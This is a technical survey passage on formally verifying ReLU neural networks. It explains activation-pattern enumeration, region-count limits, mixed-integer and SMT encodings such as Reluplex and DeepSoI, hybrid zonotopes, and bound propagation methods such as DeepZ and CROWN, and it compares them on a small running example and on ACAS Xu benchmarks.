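The full single-threaded version solved 166 instances, and running it on 12 threads solved all 180. The 14 instances solved only with 12 threads all concern property 1, which only requires the "clear of conflict" output to stay below 1500. On network 1-1 that output is always below 1, so even a crude merged analysis can prove the property, whereas enumeration visits every pattern regardless of the margin.

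Separate patterns are easy to divide among processors. On property 2 with network 4-2, one laptop thread went through 484,555 patterns in 655 seconds, while a 48-core server took about 15 seconds. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their optimisations to ACAS Xu, but they expect other small control networks to behave similarly.

### How many patterns are feasible

None of these changes affects the number of patterns. For property 9 on network 3-3, the count is 338,600 with both the original implementation and the improved one, but the running time fell from 12,576 seconds to 88 seconds.

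An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible activation patterns, but a verifier encounters far fewer, and the number varies enormously. Tran and colleagues found 421 for network 2-8 on the input set of property 3. On property 7, whose input set is the entire input space, the improved verifier went through hundreds of millions of patterns in 99 minutes before it found a violation.

Enumeration becomes much harder with more inputs. Tran and colleagues tried exact enumeration on networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, letting every pixel of a given image vary slightly. For a network of 140 neurons, they could prove that the classification stays the same when each normalised pixel value changes by up to 0.0058. For larger changes, the computer ran out of memory. Four networks with between 250 and 4,000 neurons gave no result within an hour. Bak and colleagues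 completed the enumeration for image networks with thousands of neurons when the permitted change was small enough, but they consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks.

The number of inputs matters so much because it limits how many pieces each layer can cut the input space into. Within a region where all the neurons of the first k layers have fixed branches, each neuron of the next layer receives an affine function of the input, so its switching boundary there is a hyperplane. If the layer has n neurons and the network has d inputs, these hyperplanes cut the region into at most about nᵈ pieces. Each of the h hidden layers can multiply the number of pieces by that factor, so the running time given earlier contains n^(h·d).

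The optimality result of Froese and colleagues shows that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the number of inputs must remain in the exponent of the running time, even for networks with one hidden layer. If the depth can grow, deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single numerical input.

These are worst cases, and Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer regions on average. A network with a single input shows why. Its regions are intervals, and a new interval begins only where some neuron's input crosses zero. For one neuron to create many intervals, its input has to cross zero many times, which takes steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Random weights rarely produce such slopes, and they seem hard to learn through training.

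Their heuristic estimate for a network with N neurons and d inputs is at most about Nᵈ/d! regions over the whole input space, or about 20 billion for 300 neurons and five inputs. The hundreds of millions of patterns for property 7, where the search stopped early, are compatible with this estimate, but it is for random networks and ACAS Xu networks are trained.

Hanin and Rolnick also tried to increase the number of regions through training. They trained a 96-neuron network on digit images with some labels randomised, which it had to memorise, and counted regions along straight lines through the input space, where the estimate is 96. Memorising more labels raised the count only slightly. They trained another network of the same size to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. Its count started near the estimated 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and never exceeded a small multiple of that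 number. These experiments used lines and planes, so they provide little direct evidence about sets with hundreds of dimensions.

Counting the patterns in advance is also intractable in general. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. A #P-hard counting problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one region, and under common assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count even to within an exponential factor.

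The count also depends on how a region is defined, because different activation patterns can produce the same affine function. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with six neurons that computes max(-y, min(0, -x)). It has seven activation patterns, five of which cover regions with nonzero area, but only three affine pieces. Enumerating patterns therefore repeats some work. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for typical weights most activation regions have different slopes, so the repetition is small in those cases.

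### Walking between neighbouring regions

A verifier can also start from one input and move outwards, region by region. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that begins with the activation pattern of a chosen point. The pattern's path condition has one inequality per neuron, but most are redundant because the others imply them. To find the inequalities that form real boundaries, the algorithm reverses each one in turn and uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new set. If one does, there is a neighbouring region across that boundary, and the algorithm adds it to a queue unless it has already been visited. The algorithm stops when the queue is empty.

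In the running example, reversing the inequality for z1 leads from the active-active triangle to one neighbour, and reversing the one for z2 leads to another. The opposite triangle is two steps away. In a larger example with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, only four of the 20 inequalities bounded the starting region. The walk found 91 regions in the input square, whereas 20 lines can cut the whole plane into as many as 211.

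The walk is more complicated in deeper networks. Switching a neuron in an early layer changes the affine functions that all later neurons receive, so their old inequalities no longer apply. Xu and colleagues therefore walk between the regions of the first layer and, inside each of those, between the regions of the second layer, and so on.

The walk can stop at any time, and it examines the area around the chosen input first. Xu and colleagues contrast this with methods that must pass the whole input set through the network before analysing anything. That criticism applies to layer-by-layer enumeration but not to depth-first enumeration, which reaches its first output almost at once. However, the walk needs up to one linear program per neuron for every region, while star splitting shares its tests among all the patterns that begin the same way.

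*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that verifies one kind of deep network, the two-level lattice network, in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. The algorithm works by visiting the regions between hyperplanes. But rewriting an ordinary deep network as a two-level lattice network can take exponentially more neurons.

### What enumeration gives besides a proof

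When enumeration runs to the end, the final stars together form the exact set of possible outputs. A verifier can reuse them to check other properties with the same input set, as Böing and colleagues could with their patterns. This saves most of the work, because computing the stars took about 95% of the verification time in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

If the property fails, the verifier can also describe every counterexample. It intersects each final star with the unsafe set, which adds inequalities on α. Because α is still the original input, these inequalities define the counterexamples. If the property in the running example were y ≤ 1.5, the counterexamples would be the part of the right-hand triangle with x1 > 0.75, plus a small corner of each of the two triangles next to it. Tran and colleagues did this for a modified version of property 3, which 60 of the 421 final stars violated.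 Once they had the stars, constructing the complete set of counterexamples took about one second.

Froese and colleagues note that enumerating the affine pieces also gives the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change as the input moves. This constant is the largest slope of any piece. In the running example the slopes are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, -1) and (0, 0), so the constant is 2 in Euclidean distance.

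Some safety arguments need the network's individual linear pieces. A control barrier function is positive or zero on a set of states that a controller must never leave, and the controller keeps the function from falling below zero. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) verifies barrier functions that are ReLU networks. This requires finding the slope of each piece and checking the places where pieces meet.

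Zhang and colleagues give the example b(x) = 1 - |x1| - |x2|. Every piece passes the usual test, because on each one some control input keeps b from falling. But the two pieces that meet at (0, 1) require opposite control inputs, and the system escapes there. To keep the number of pieces down, Zhang and colleagues examine only those that touch the boundary b = 0 and use a merged analysis to discard the rest.

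Enumeration can also compare two networks, such as a large one and a compressed copy. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) take each final star of the first network, send the inputs it describes through the second, and compare the two outputs as affine functions of the same α.

Numerical errors can undermine enumeration's claim to exactness. When a network is compared with a copy that differs only in how its weights are rounded, matching neurons switch at almost the same place, so splitting on both leaves extremely thin regions of the input space. On one such region, the linear programming solver returned very different results for the same problem depending on what it had solved before. Teuber and colleagues therefore discard a branch as infeasible only after checking it at least once with exact rational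 arithmetic. Bak and colleagues used a numerical solver in their ACAS Xu experiments and did not account for rounding errors, so their results are exact only if rounding never changed the outcome of a test.

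## What happens when all patterns go into one exact formula?

A verifier can write the whole network as one formula, without listing activation patterns, and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input satisfies it. The formula has variables for the network's inputs and for each neuron's value before and after the ReLU. Linear equations describe the weights and biases, and linear inequalities describe the input set I and the unsafe set U. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

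Only the ReLUs need more than linear constraints. The formula includes both branches of each ReLU, and the solver decides which cases to check and in what order.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable neuron with one such variable. Let z be the neuron's input, with bounds l < 0 < u, let h be its output, and let d be a switch that must equal 0 or 1. The constraints are

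h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z - l(1 - d).

Setting d = 0 selects the inactive branch, because the third constraint forces h to 0 and h ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. Setting d = 1 selects the active branch, because the second and fourth constraints give h = z and h ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0. The remaining constraint in each case holds automatically because z lies between l and u.

In the running example, both neurons have l = -2 and u = 2. To find the largest output, the solver maximises h1 + h2 subject to:

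- -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2·d1, h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 - d1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 2·d2, h2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 - d2)
- d1 and d2 each equal 0 or 1

The four settings of d1 and d2 are the four activation patterns, but the solver may not need to try them all. It starts by letting each d take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The constraint h ≤ u·d now requires d ≥ h/u, and h ≤ z - l(1 - d) requires d ≤ (z - l - h)/(-l). Some d satisfies both only if h/u ≤ (z - l - h)/(-l). Multiplying by u and by -l, which are both positive, and collecting the terms in h gives

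h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains both branches of the neuron. Bound propagation methods use the same triangle without the variable d.

In the example, the line is h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so the relaxed maximum is 3, which the solver reaches at the input (1, 0) with d1 = d2 = 0.75. That is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the solver fixes one switch. With d1 = 0, the relaxed maximum falls to 2, and the solver can drop both patterns in which the first neuron is inactive without fixing d2. With d1 = 1, the maximum is still 3, so the solver must also try d2 = 0 and d2 = 1, each of which gives 2. The proof takes five linear programs, compared with ten for star enumeration. Part of the saving comes from finding l and u by addition.

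### How the bounds decide the difficulty

The encoding stays exact if l and u are looser than necessary, but the relaxation gets worse. Katz and colleagues used a version with one very large constant M in place of both -l and u, which changes the relaxed line to h ≤ (z + M)/2. If M is 1,000, the relaxed maximum in the running example is 1,001, and it stays above 500 after the solver has fixed either switch. Unless the solver tightens M by itself, it can't rule out any pattern until it has fixed both switches, so it visits all four patterns.

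Tighter bounds can also remove switches, because the encoding needs only h = z or h = 0 for a neuron that the bounds show is stable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute bounds in stages. They first use interval arithmetic, which takes little time, and then solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. They also compute the bounds for the neighbourhood of the image they are checking, where many more neurons are stable than over all possible images.

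Removing each of these choices showed how much time it saved. The task was to decide, for every test image of a handwritten digit, whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could alter the classification. The full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Starting directly with linear programs raised the average to 7.8 seconds. Computing bounds over all possible images raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of one-off preparation. Replacing l and u by -M and M, where M was the larger of -l and u, raised it to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing the bounds, because a loose bound on one neuron loosens the bounds on later layers.

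With everything switched on, the solver explored no search nodes for at least half of the images, because the preparation had left almost nothing to search in the exact formula.

The number of unstable neurons consequently predicts the running time better than the size of the network does:

| Network for digit images | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, robust training with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
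| Small convolutional, same training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, robust training with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

The 500-neuron network took nearly seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064 neurons. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the times, since the slowest network has fewer of them than the third network. The slowest network was also the only one where the bounds never ruled out any of the nine wrong digits in advance, and the verifier ran out of time on about 16% of its images.

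When the search does finish, it gives the exact error rate under attack instead of a range. For the small convolutional network in the second row, that rate is 4.38%. It was previously known only to lie between 4.11%, the share of images that were misclassified or successfully attacked, and 5.82%, the share that the best earlier proof method could not prove safe.

### Handing the "or" to an SMT solver

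Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept the "or" directly. A SAT engine selects which alternatives to assume true, and a separate arithmetic solver checks whether those selections are consistent. Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU for these solvers as ite(z ≥ 0, z, 0), essentially the expression a state-merging symbolic executor would produce.

Four SMT solvers ran on the formulas, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, ran on the version with the large M. Each of eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks tested whether an output could reach a certain value, and in every case it could. With four hours per query, CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and MathSAT needed 34 minutes for the easier one. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that only the five that timed out required splitting.

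Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' results on exact arithmetic and the lack of built-in support for ReLUs. The encodings also differ in that the arithmetic solver gets no constraint from a neuron until the SAT engine picks a side of its "or", whereas an undecided d still contributes the triangle. Gurobi's triangles were very loose here, so we can't conclude much from the comparison about mixed-integer programming with good bounds.

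### Reluplex postpones the split

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, treats the ReLU as a basic kind of constraint and avoids choosing a branch for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, lets some values break their bounds for a while, and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's output h temporarily disagree with its input z. It proceeds as follows:

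1. Repair any variable that is outside its bounds.
2. If some neuron has h different from max(z, 0), change h to match z or z to match h.
3. Return to step 1, since the change may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split on it, trying z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately.

The worked example has one input x and two neurons, with inputs z1 = x and z2 = -x and outputs h1 and h2. The network's output is y = h1 + h2. The solver must determine whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All values start at zero, so y is too small, and the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h1 + h2 true, it raises h1 to 0.5. The first neuron now has output 0.5 and input 0, so the solver raises z1 to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and z2 to -0.5. The second neuron already has the right output, 0, so the solver has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting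 on either neuron.

Repairs alone can't prove that no solution exists, so proofs also depend on bounds. As it runs, Reluplex uses its equations to tighten the range of each variable, and it fixes a neuron's branch whenever the range no longer includes both signs. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening fixed the branches of all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, the solver finds the split that caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

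Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Reluplex's deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69 across the ten properties. On property 3, the average maximum depth was only 22, but Reluplex made 52,080 splits on 42 networks, or 1,240 per network. Tran and colleagues later found only 421 feasible patterns for one of those networks on the same property, and enumerating them takes 420 splits. The networks differ too much for a firm comparison, but delaying splits evidently doesn't guarantee fewer splits than plain enumeration.

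*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up to Reluplex, describes lazy splitting as one case of a general strategy of keeping high-level structure available to the solver. A solver that receives only "or" statements cannot identify one as a ReLU that a small repair might satisfy.

Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that misleads a digit classifier. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

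### From single repairs to a total error

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that fixing a neuron in the repair loop can break a linear constraint, and fixing that constraint can break the neuron again. The solver may repeat these two repairs until it splits.

DeepSoI considers all the neurons together, within the triangle relaxation. For a neuron with input z and output h, it defines the error as the smaller of h - z and h. The error is zero exactly when h = max(z, 0), so a point with zero total error is a real counterexample. Once DeepSoI assumes a branch for every neuron, the total error becomes a linear function, which a linear program can minimise. DeepSoI then flips the assumed branch of a random neuron and solves again. It always accepts a flip that lowers the total, and occasionally accepts one that raises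 it to avoid staying in a local minimum. After two rejected flips, it stops searching and splits on a neuron, usually the one whose flips have changed the total most.

Suppose DeepSoI looks for an input with y ≥ 2.5 in the running example. The smallest total error is 0.5 for each of the three patterns with at least one active neuron, and 2.5 when both neurons are inactive. No pattern has zero error, so no such input exists. On a large network, DeepSoI couldn't try every pattern, so it needs the surrounding search to complete a proof.

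Wu and colleagues compared three exact approaches on 990 robustness queries about 11 image networks, with an hour for each query and the same starting bounds. Relaxation and splitting without DeepSoI answered 463 queries, the mixed-integer encoding answered 673, and DeepSoI answered 730. The mixed-integer encoding answered one to seven more queries than DeepSoI on four networks, three of which were among the smaller ones. DeepSoI answered more on five networks, by up to 31 queries.

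Wu and colleagues built DeepSoI into Marabou, a solver that began as a rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSoI has replaced the original Reluplex procedure as the default. The solver also recomputes bounds for the whole network each time it reaches a new point in the search. It performs splits by changing only the bounds of existing variables, so it doesn't have to add equations and rebuild its tables. This change more than halved the running time of its simplex engine. Neither approach is best on every problem, so Marabou has an optional mode that tightens the bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program.

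### Hybrid zonotopes

Mixed-integer constraints can also describe a set that a verifier stores and reuses. A star set covers one activation pattern. A hybrid zonotope covers all of them, because it contains switches. It consists of every point

c + Gξ + Hβ,

where each entry of ξ lies between -1 and 1, each entry of β is exactly -1 or 1, and ξ and β together satisfy a list of linear equations. The columns of H are the binary generators. Fixing β leaves an ordinary convex set, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary generators is a union of up to 2ᵏ convex pieces.

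*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build a hybrid zonotope from a network. The graph of a single ReLU over the range from -a to a consists of two line segments. Each segment is the intersection of a parallelogram with a shifted copy of itself, and a single binary generator selects which of the two copies to use. Joining n neurons gives a set with 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n equations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it needs 1,200 continuous generators, 300 binary generators and 900 equations, no matter how many patterns are feasible.

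Verification is still hard with this compact form, because checking whether the set touches U is again a mixed-integer program with one switch per neuron. But the form relates inputs to outputs, so if the input set changes, the verifier can intersect the stored set with the new inputs without rebuilding the network's description. That suits control systems, where the network acts repeatedly and each step's outcome determines the next input. Each step adds n binary generators, so ten steps with a 300-neuron controller add 3,000.

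To be reusable, however, the stored set needs a range from -a to a that is wide enough for every input set the verifier might consider. It therefore keeps a switch for each neuron, including neurons that are stable on the inputs of interest. Tjeng and colleagues got much of their speed from removing those switches.

A verifier can shrink the problem by letting some binary entries take any value between -1 and 1, which turns part of the exact merge into an over-approximating one. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) proves that, for its own construction, relaxing every binary entry gives the tightest possible convex set. Unless P = NP, no construction that is always small and quick to build can have this property, because a single linear program over the relaxed set would then settle any verification problem. The exact representation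 can also be used during training, as in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025).

### When stored paths repay their enumeration

Enumerated patterns can be reused too, but the time saved has to make up for the time it took to find them. If enumeration takes time E, each check on the stored paths takes c, and each run on the single formula takes m, enumeration saves time overall once more than E/(m - c) properties are checked. In the 38-ReLU experiment of Böing and colleagues, where the property was network equivalence, that meant about two dozen properties if MathSAT solved the single formula, but only one if Z3 did. The break-even point therefore depends mostly on the solver used for the single formula.

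Few applications have 24 properties to check on one network. Katz and colleagues' list for ACAS Xu has ten, but no network has to satisfy more than five of them. Robustness checks involve thousands of properties, one for each image, but each concerns a small neighbourhood in which most neurons are stable. Enumerating the patterns of the entire input space would produce a vast number that no check needs. Reuse makes most sense for a small network whose specification is long or still changing, and whose properties cover much the same inputs.

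The figures also favour enumeration because Böing and colleagues ran both the enumeration and the path checks in parallel on a 72-processor server. Measured in processor time, the break-even point could be much higher. The order of the checks also had a large effect on running time. For a smaller network with 19 ReLUs, a run that listed all 524,288 conceivable paths before testing any of them hadn't finished after five days. Discarding infeasible paths after each layer reduced the time to five hours, and doing this in parallel reduced it to 50 minutes.

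### Exact formulas in current tools

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes both SMT and mixed-integer methods as computationally demanding. PyRAT relies on over-approximating sets instead, and it came third in the 2026 competition.

Several other entrants still use exact formulas for part of the work, according to Ladner and colleagues. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds for intermediate layers. Vibecheck, which came second, includes mixed-integer solving among its methods. Bright, which came seventh, runs its own search and can pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver under certain conditions. By then the search has fixed some branches, so the solver receives a formula with fewer switches.

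NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still uses the SMT approach. It learns from contradictions, as a SAT engine does, but checks each partial choice of branches with an over-approximation of the network instead of the general-purpose arithmetic of a traditional SMT solver. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition but did not enter in 2026.

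## How do bound propagation and linear relaxation merge all patterns, and what do they lose?

An exact formula keeps both branches of every unstable neuron, so the solver still has to search through them. An over-approximating merge removes this search by enclosing the two branches of each unstable ReLU in one simple set. The verifier carries bounds through the network for all inputs at once, so the output bounds hold for every input in I, whichever activation pattern it follows. Albarghouthi describes this as executing the network on an infinite set instead of a single input.

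*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation, the method that static analysers use on programs, to neural networks. In one of its examples, an attacker may brighten 84 pixels in an image of the digit 8. If each pixel is a 64-bit number, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images. AI2 encloses them all in one geometric shape, computes a new shape after each layer and checks that every point in the last shape corresponds to the label 8. A single run proved that a convolutional network gives all of these images the label 8.

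The shape determines how long the analysis takes and which relations between neurons it keeps. The running example is small enough to compare shapes by hand. Its neurons receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, with both inputs between -1 and 1. The exact range of the output y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is 0 to 2, and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r. After the affine map Wu + b, the midpoints are Wc + b and the half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], so the output of an unstable neuron ranges from 0 to u. Each layer needs two matrix-vector products, so IBP takes about twice the work of running the network on one input.

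In the running example, this is the crude merge from earlier, which lets y range from 0 to 4. But y cannot reach 4, because both neurons would have to output 2 at the same input, and z1 is 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 is 2 only at (1, -1). Intervals keep no relations between neurons, so the analysis cannot use the fact that raising x2 increases z1 and decreases z2.

Interval bounds can be much wider than the true ranges even if no neuron is unstable. Consider a network whose layers turn (a, b) into (a + b, a - b), with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Apart from constants, two such layers double a and b. Interval propagation doubles the widths at every layer, so two layers quadruple them. After ten layers, the true ranges are 32 times as wide as at the start, and the computed ranges are 1,024 times as wide.

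### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the relations that intervals discard. It represents each neuron by an expression

c + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + ... + ap·εp,

where each noise symbol ε can take any value from -1 to 1. Several neurons can share a symbol, which records how they vary together. An affine layer only scales and adds these expressions, so it loses nothing, and the ten-layer network above would come out exactly right.

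An unstable ReLU does require an approximation. AI2 writes it as a conditional with two cases and joins the results as a program analyser would, but joining zonotopes is slow and imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this general-purpose join with a formula made for the ReLU. Their system, DeepZ, computes the output h of an unstable neuron as

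h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u - l) and μ = -ul/(2(u - l)).

On a graph of h against z, this is a parallelogram between the lines h = λz and h = λ(z - l). Other slopes λ also give valid parallelograms. For slopes up to u/(u - l), the area is (1 - λ)·u·(u - l), which decreases as λ increases. For steeper slopes, the area is λ·(-l)·(u - l), which increases with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u - l), the slope used in the formula.

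In the running example, ε1 and ε2 stand for the two inputs, and λ and μ are both 0.5. The outputs are

- h1 = 0.5(ε1 + ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3
- h2 = 0.5(ε1 - ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4

and ε2 cancels when they are added. This leaves y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which ranges from -1 to 3. The cancellation brings the upper bound down from 4 to 3. However, the lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals give, and plainly too low, since a sum of ReLUs can't be negative. The parallelogram is to blame: at z = -2 it allows any output from -1 to 0. Neither method is always better, and a verifier that runs both can combine their results into the range from 0 to 3.

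DeepZ adds one noise symbol for each unstable neuron, and the work at each ReLU is proportional to the number of symbols. Larger input sets tend to make more neurons unstable, so they slow DeepZ down as well as making it less precise. Singh and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 34,688 neurons, trained for robustness with DiffAI. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties and took 5 seconds on average. For changes of up to 0.3, it proved 37% and took 17 seconds. On a network of 88,500 neurons, it again proved 97% for changes of up to 0.1, but took 133 seconds. DeepZ also rounds its coefficients outwards, so rounding errors can't invalidate its proofs, though they might invalidate results in the enumeration experiments on ACAS Xu.

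### The triangle

Relaxing the switches in the mixed-integer encoding gave a tighter shape, the triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

The triangle relaxation has the same upper edge as DeepZ's parallelogram but half the area. A verifier can write the triangle's inequalities for all the unstable neurons, add the equations for the affine layers, and find the largest output with a linear program. This keeps every linear relation between the neurons, including those in different layers. If all the methods use the same l and u, no other method in this comparison can give tighter bounds.

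In the running example, the minimum is 0 and the maximum, which occurs at the input (1, 0), is the 3 found earlier. Each neuron outputs 1 there, but its triangle allows up to 1.5. The excess comes from relaxing each neuron without considering which outputs the two can produce together.

Greater precision requires solving linear programs. One is enough to bound the output, but finding the tightest l and u for every neuron takes two more per neuron, and linear programming solvers run inefficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). Eliminating the hidden neurons and writing everything in terms of the inputs is also impractical, since the number of inequalities can then grow exponentially with depth, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. The number grows because each unstable neuron has two lower bounds, 0 and z, and each leads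 to further inequalities in later layers.

### Backward linear bounds

Keeping only one lower bound per neuron avoids that growth. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, did this in a method called CROWN. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, developed from abstract interpretation, is mathematically identical according to Baader and colleagues. Both enclose an unstable neuron between two lines:

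αz ≤ h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. CROWN uses α = 1 if u is at least as large as -l, and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
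3. Substitute the weights and biases to express the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the maximum or minimum of this linear function over the input set. If the set is a box, simple arithmetic is enough.

In the running example, the upper line of each neuron is (z + 2)/2, so y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. As with the zonotope, the dependence on x2 cancels, because CROWN substitutes numbers only at the end. For the lower bound, u equals -l, so both lower lines have slope 1 and y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1. This gives a minimum of -2, the worst lower bound so far.

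CROWN needs a neuron's l and u before it can draw the neuron's two lines, and it finds them with the same backward procedure. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total, compared with mn² for intervals. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one and so uses the same parallelogram as DeepZ. On an image network with seven layers, six of them with 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved robustness against pixel changes 26% larger on average than Fast-Lin did, but it took 17 seconds per image instead of 9.

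DeepPoly can also keep some cases separate when combined with trace partitioning, which lets a program analyser keep selected paths apart. This combination was used to prove robustness for an image under rotation.

### Optimising the lower slopes

Since any α between 0 and 1 is valid, there is no need to settle for a fixed rule. In the running example, the general lower bound is

y ≥ (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 - α2)·x2.

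Its minimum over the input square is -2 times the larger of the two slopes. Slopes of 1 give -2, slopes of 0.5 give the zonotope's bound of -1, and slopes of 0 give the exact answer, 0. CROWN's rule minimises the area of each neuron's relaxation, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for good slopes with gradient methods, the kind used to train networks. Their method, now usually called α-CROWN, computes how the output bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and brings any that leave the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The bound is valid after every step, so the search can stop at any time, but each step requires another full pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats DeepPoly as the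 special case of α-CROWN with no steps.

With l and u fixed for all the hidden neurons, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the triangle linear program. But α-CROWN can get a tighter bound than that linear program, because the l and u of later neurons depend on the slopes of earlier ones, so better slopes can shrink the later triangles. A linear program can't do this, since treating l and u as variables would make the constraints nonlinear. In one example from Xu and colleagues, CROWN's initial bound was much looser than the linear program's, but optimising the slopes made it tighter than the linear program's within 200 steps. Solving a new linear program with the improved l and u then tightened the bound slightly further. On a GPU, the gradient search can be 10 to 100 times as fast as solving a linear program. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition,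 optimises the bounds of hidden layers and outputs together in this way.

In the running example, however, no choice of slope can improve the upper bound. Both neurons have positive output weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 | One range per neuron |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | -1 | 3 | Shared noise symbols |
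| Triangle | 0 | 3 | All linear relations between neurons |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | -2 | 3 | One lower and one upper line per neuron |
| α-CROWN, best slopes | 0 | 3 | The same, with adjusted lower lines |
| True range | 0 | 2 | |

None of these methods proves that y ≤ 2.5.

### Branches that no input takes

The gap between 2 and 3 can cause more problems in later layers. For example, a neuron in a second hidden layer might have input z3 = y - 2.5 and output h3 = ReLU(z3). Since y never exceeds 2, z3 never exceeds -0.5, so the neuron is inactive on every input. But the merged upper bound for y is 3, which allows z3 to reach 0.5, so the neuron looks unstable and merging adds a branch that no input takes.

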